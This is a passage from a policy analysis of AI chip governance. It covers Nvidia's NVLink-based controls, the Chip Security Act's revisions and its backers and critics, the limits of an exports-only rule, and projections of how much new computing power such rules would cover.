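Rules for Nvidia's products would not affect the networks that connect other companies' AI chips. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips have their own fast links. AMD supports UALink, an open alternative to NVLink, and the first production switch to support it shipped in mid-2026. Ethernet is also moving into the short, fast connections where NVLink has been strongest. Dell'Oro Group's *AI Back-End Ethernet Sales More Than Double in 3Q2026* (2026) reports that Ethernet equipment for these connections has entered volume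 production.

### Other companies' chips in Nvidia's racks

NVLink Fusion, a programme Nvidia announced in May 2025, could slightly extend governance coverage beyond Nvidia's own AI chips by letting other companies connect their processors to its hardware through NVLink. Partners that make ordinary server processors to work beside Nvidia's GPUs wouldn't add to coverage, because the AI chips are still Nvidia's. Amazon matters more because it said in December 2025 that it was designing its own future AI chip, Trainium4, to work with NVLink Fusion.

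NVLink switches could count Trainium4 chips and limit traffic between them, but Amazon would have to provide the keys to prove each chip's identity. If Amazon kept its 6% to 9% share of the computing power sold and connected every new chip through Nvidia's switches, features in those switches could cover 71% to 74% of new computing power instead of 65%. Google's and AMD's chips would still not be covered. If Amazon disliked the conditions, it could also leave NVLink Fusion and return to its own links, which would end the added coverage.

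### Small groups and large laboratories

A fixed set would constrain training more than a location check or a meter that only reports, and buyers would probably accept it more readily than a licence that could stop their chips. It suits exports best. A neocloud in Malaysia that only serves finished models could use single-rack groups and lose little, but a customer could not combine hundreds of those racks for ordinary training.

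A leading US laboratory is a harder case because its normal work needs tens of thousands of chips connected in one group. If the approved group were as large as its data centre, the limit would only stop the laboratory from connecting that data centre to others. If the group were one rack, the laboratory couldn't train a frontier model by ordinary methods, and it would have as much reason to move its training to TPUs or Trainium chips as if an authority had refused it a licence.

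## Could rules for Nvidia alone grow into rules for every chipmaker?

Rules for Nvidia's exported chips could probably grow to cover every chipmaker's exports, because the location-check bill drafted in Congress applies to all chipmakers. But the bill leaves out chips used in the United States, which provide nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on exported AI chips. Eight House members from both parties introduced a matching bill on May 15, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill left out Foster's earlier idea of keeping unlicensed chips from starting up.

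Supporters of the Chip Security Act have tried to pass it as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has approved every year for more than half a century. The first attempt, a draft amendment from August 2025 (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, 2025), failed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. In June the House sponsor, Bill Huizenga of Michigan, offered a further revision as an amendment to the next defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

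The table compares it with the original text, from congress.wiki, and the committee's version.

| Version | Deadline after enactment | What exported chips would need |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025, as introduced | 180 days | Location verification, before export |
| March 2026, House committee | One year | A mechanism that can reveal diversion, "to the maximum extent practicable" |
| June 2026, Huizenga's amendment | One year | The same, as far as it fits the Commerce Department's own recommendations |

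The requirement became looser with each revision. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) assumes that industry pressure led to the longer deadlines, though she has no legal training. Her better point is that the committee's version accepts inspections as one way to comply but only requires them to be "periodic", so an owner who knows the date could hide the evidence before the auditors arrive. Nuclear inspectors avoid this problem by coming at random or at short notice.

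By July 2026 the Act was one of three export-control bills on their way into the defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the other two. The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop all American chipmakers from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines. A separate Senate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay 10% to 30% of the fines collected to people who report smuggling.

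On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the three bills to the defence bill, which Faisal reports was the last approval needed. House Republicans published the text on December 8. A summary by the Russian news agency RIA Novosti describes limits on chip sales to China but doesn't mention location checks, so it doesn't show whether the Chip Security Act is in the final version. The defence bill still needs to pass both chambers and get the president's signature.

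### Supporters and opponents

The Act has support from groups that disagree on many other issues. FDD Action (2026), which lobbies for a hawkish foreign policy, endorsed it because the Bureau of Industry and Security can't keep up with the current scale of smuggling. American Compass, a conservative think tank, asked congressional leaders to keep all three bills in the final text. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, also support the Act. Warren told the December hearing that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged".

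The Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet have opposed its tracking requirements. Nvidia and AMD lobbied the White House to remove or soften the defence bill's limits on chip exports to China (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). The Chinese government also objected, calling the three bills a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

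### Every chipmaker, but only abroad

Huizenga's amendment applies to products by their export classification, the code under which US export rules list them, and doesn't name Nvidia. The main codes are 3A090, for advanced chips, and 4A090, for computers that contain them. AMD's Instinct chips and Google's TPUs therefore need the same check as Nvidia's chips if they fall under those codes. The duty falls on companies that design chips, so it wouldn't apply to TSMC, which only manufactures them. The definition excludes chips that mainly route network traffic, so the Act couldn't require the features for network switches that might reveal the size of a cluster.

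The amendment accepts four kinds of mechanism:

- periodic inspections or inventories at the approved site
- regular statements from an American company, or another that Commerce trusts, that it still controls all the chips
- timed replies to a landmark server
- any other method that Commerce finds reliable

Only the timed reply requires a governance feature. Google could probably comply for the TPUs in its own foreign data centres by signing a statement, and Amazon could do the same for Trainium. Commerce could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. The Act could therefore legally bind every chipmaker while Nvidia's chips remained the only ones with a working governance feature.

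Under the June amendment, the Act doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geographic lock or a location check that needs new hardware. But the amendment still doesn't ban kill switches, and Commerce keeps whatever other powers it has under export law.

The exemption for chips in the United States matters most for frontier training. Epoch AI estimated that 78% of new computing power went to the United States in the first half of 2026. A perfect check on chips elsewhere would cover the other 22%, or about 17% if Chinese designers supplied five percentage points of that. An Nvidia-only rule that applied both in the United States and abroad would cover about 65% of new computing power, nearly four times the 17% figure.

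### The clause on incentives

One provision in the amendment does go beyond exports. It would require Commerce to start an assessment on the day the Act becomes law and, as part of it, to "develop incentives for facilitating industry-wide incorporation" of the mechanisms. A later provision repeats the instruction to develop incentives for any stronger mechanisms that Commerce identifies.

The clause provides no money, sets no target and doesn't oblige any chipmaker to accept an incentive. But the exemption for chips in the United States covers only "requirements or regulations", not incentives. Commerce could therefore use the clause to encourage Google to add a feature to TPUs in Iowa, even though it couldn't use the Act to require one.

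The main incentive is easier exporting. Commerce's report to Congress, due within 210 days, must include any recommendations for loosening export controls on chips that carry a mechanism. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* describes the same aim in the committee's version, with "streamlined and larger shipments" to partner countries. AMD would benefit from easier exports because it sells to customers around the world. Google would gain little for chips that stay in its American data centres, and would need another reason to add a feature to them, such as a condition in a government contract.

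### From one company to all of them

The argument for starting with Nvidia is that the company would show that the technique works on real fleets and how much it costs. Rivals and trade groups could then no longer object that a general rule is infeasible. Nvidia would also want its competitors to carry the same burden, so it would support a law that covers them.

Nvidia took the technique from private demonstrations to a compulsory tool for foreign neoclouds in about a year. But nobody has shown publicly that the tool can withstand an owner who tries to cheat. Google may not need Nvidia's example, since it reportedly tracks its TPUs already. AMD would have to show that a check works with its own keys and firmware.

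Less is known about cost. The Foundation for American Innovation (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that a small team of software engineers built a prototype for the H100 in a few weeks, which suggests development is cheap. Following up on chips that stop replying would probably cost more. Nvidia hasn't published figures for this, and its requirement is too new to have produced any. Commerce would have to estimate the costs during its assessment.

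The claim that location checks are infeasible is now much weaker. Nvidia had already called software checks "technically feasible to develop", according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and Foster says Nvidia staff told him much the same in private. The trade groups also argued that the technology should be "validated at a global deployment scale" before any law required it. The Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because chipmakers had little reason to deploy the technology worldwide without a law. Nvidia's requirement could lead to deployment at that scale without a law if enough neoclouds comply.

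However, Congress didn't wait for this evidence. The House committee voted two months before Fleet Intelligence became generally available, and the Senate's defence bill included export-control measures by July. Nvidia announced its requirement only on November 30, three days before its chief executive testified in the Senate. Nvidia may have been responding to the threat of a rule for every chipmaker, more than its requirement helped to advance that rule.

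So far, little suggests that Nvidia wants the rules to cover its rivals. Nvidia and AMD were on the same side in September's lobbying. At the December hearing, Senator Jim Banks accused Jensen Huang of now supporting a bill that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting, but Banks's measures limit sales to China, where Nvidia already expects no revenue. A location check would also give Nvidia little to complain about, since it costs roughly $69 over four years, which adds less than 0.2% to the cost of a $43,000 chip. A licence that could stop a training run would give Nvidia much more reason to want TPUs covered, but also more reason to fight the licence itself.

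### The case against starting with one company

Starting with Nvidia gives buyers time to switch to other chipmakers. This isn't a serious problem for a location check, because honest customers would lose more by switching than by accepting the check. If the Act became law at the end of December 2026, the rule for all chipmakers would also be due about 13 months after Nvidia announced its own check. Moving a large volume of orders to rivals would take 12 to 18 months, so most buyers couldn't finish in time. Smugglers need far fewer chips and might manage to switch to AMD's. A training licence would be riskier, because a large laboratory has good reason to leave Nvidia and no general law for domestic chips is on the way.

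A second objection is that a weak tool could become the most that any chipmaker has to provide. The amendment directs Commerce to use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. If that means Nvidia's current software, rivals could satisfy the rule by copying a system that an owner can remove with one command. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, argues that Nvidia's voluntary tool lacks only a standardised requirement to use it, but such a requirement would not make the removable tool any harder to fool.

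The amendment would require Commerce to review the mechanisms within two years and then annually for three more years, estimating each time what it would cost to defeat them on a large scale. Commerce could require stronger mechanisms within two years of a review. If the Act became law in December 2026, the first upgrade might not arrive until the end of 2030. That is slow, but without Nvidia's tool Commerce would have no working system to improve.

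Nvidia might also push for a standard built around its own products. Fleet Intelligence depends on Nvidia's certificates and cloud service. If auditors came to expect Nvidia's report format, AMD would have to copy it, and a neocloud with both kinds of chip might find it simpler to buy only Nvidia's.

The Act gives AMD some protection by letting Commerce accept any reliable system. The timed reply doesn't depend on the chipmaker, since a landmark server could send the same kind of challenge to any chip and check the signature against keys that each company supplies. Commerce could make this the common standard and leave the rest of the software to the chipmakers. But allowing many methods lets a company choose the weakest one that Commerce accepts.

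### Two timelines

Suppose a rule required Nvidia to put a working governance feature on every new chip from today, at home and abroad, which no current rule does. Suppose also that the world's stock of AI computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the latest year, and that Nvidia's share of new computing power falls by five percentage points a year. We can then compare a scenario in which the rule never extends beyond Nvidia with one in which it extends after two years to every chip designer outside China, covering 95% of new computing power.

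The last column shows a rule like the Chip Security Act, which would start after one year and cover exported chips from every designer outside China.

| Years from start | Nvidia's share of new computing power | Coverage if the rule never widens | Coverage if it widens after two years | Coverage of an exports-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 52% | 52% | 10% |
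| 3 | 55% | 54% | 79% | 14% |
| 4 | 50% | 52% | 89% | 16% |
| 5 | 45% | 48% | 93% | 17% |

If the rule never extends beyond Nvidia, coverage peaks at 54% and then declines, because each year's new chips outweigh all the earlier ones. If Nvidia's market share fell faster, by ten points a year, the decline would be much steeper, leaving coverage at only 31% after five years.

Widening the rule raises coverage quickly, but the two-year delay leaves a lot of computing power ungoverned. At the end of the third year, ungoverned chips would provide 3.8 times as much computing power as the whole world has at the start. More than half of that would come from chips that Nvidia's rivals sold during the first two years. Chipmakers might be able to add a location check to those chips with a software update. They couldn't add new security circuits, so if the rule required a tamper-resistant licence, those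 chips would stay ungoverned until they wore out or became obsolete.

The exports-only figures are maximums because they assume that every exported chip has a working feature, although the Act would also accept inspections and signed statements.

### What decides between them

If the Act passes, how easily a domestic rule could follow would depend largely on which mechanisms Commerce accepts. If Commerce required a timed reply from every exported chip, AMD, Google and Amazon would have to build and maintain that feature. They would probably use the same firmware on chips sold domestically, because a separate version would cost extra. A later domestic rule would then only need to require them to turn the feature on. If Commerce accepted signed statements instead, these companies might not build the feature, and a domestic rule would have to make them develop it first.

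That later rule is the biggest uncertainty. The coalition behind the 42–0 vote wants to keep American chips away from China, which gives it no reason to monitor laboratories in the United States. A domestic rule would need support from people worried about what American developers train. Foster plans to propose a licence for operating advanced chips, but it would face opponents, including the leading laboratories, that the Chip Security Act avoids by exempting chips in the United States.

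How fast Nvidia loses market share also matters. The shortage of high-bandwidth memory will hold rivals back through most of 2027, so a domestic rule passed by then would leave a smaller gap than one passed in 2029.

Even the export rule could shrink, because the amendment lets Commerce waive its requirements. Commerce would have to find that a requirement puts an undue burden on American competitiveness, that it conflicts with national security, and that existing export powers can't deal with a large supply of foreign chips outside the rule. It would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. Those conditions look hard to meet at present, because the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, according to a former US official cited by FDD Action. The MATCH Act's limits on chipmaking machines would help preserve that lead. If Huawei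 nevertheless began exporting competitive chips in large numbers, American chipmakers would have a strong argument for a waiver.
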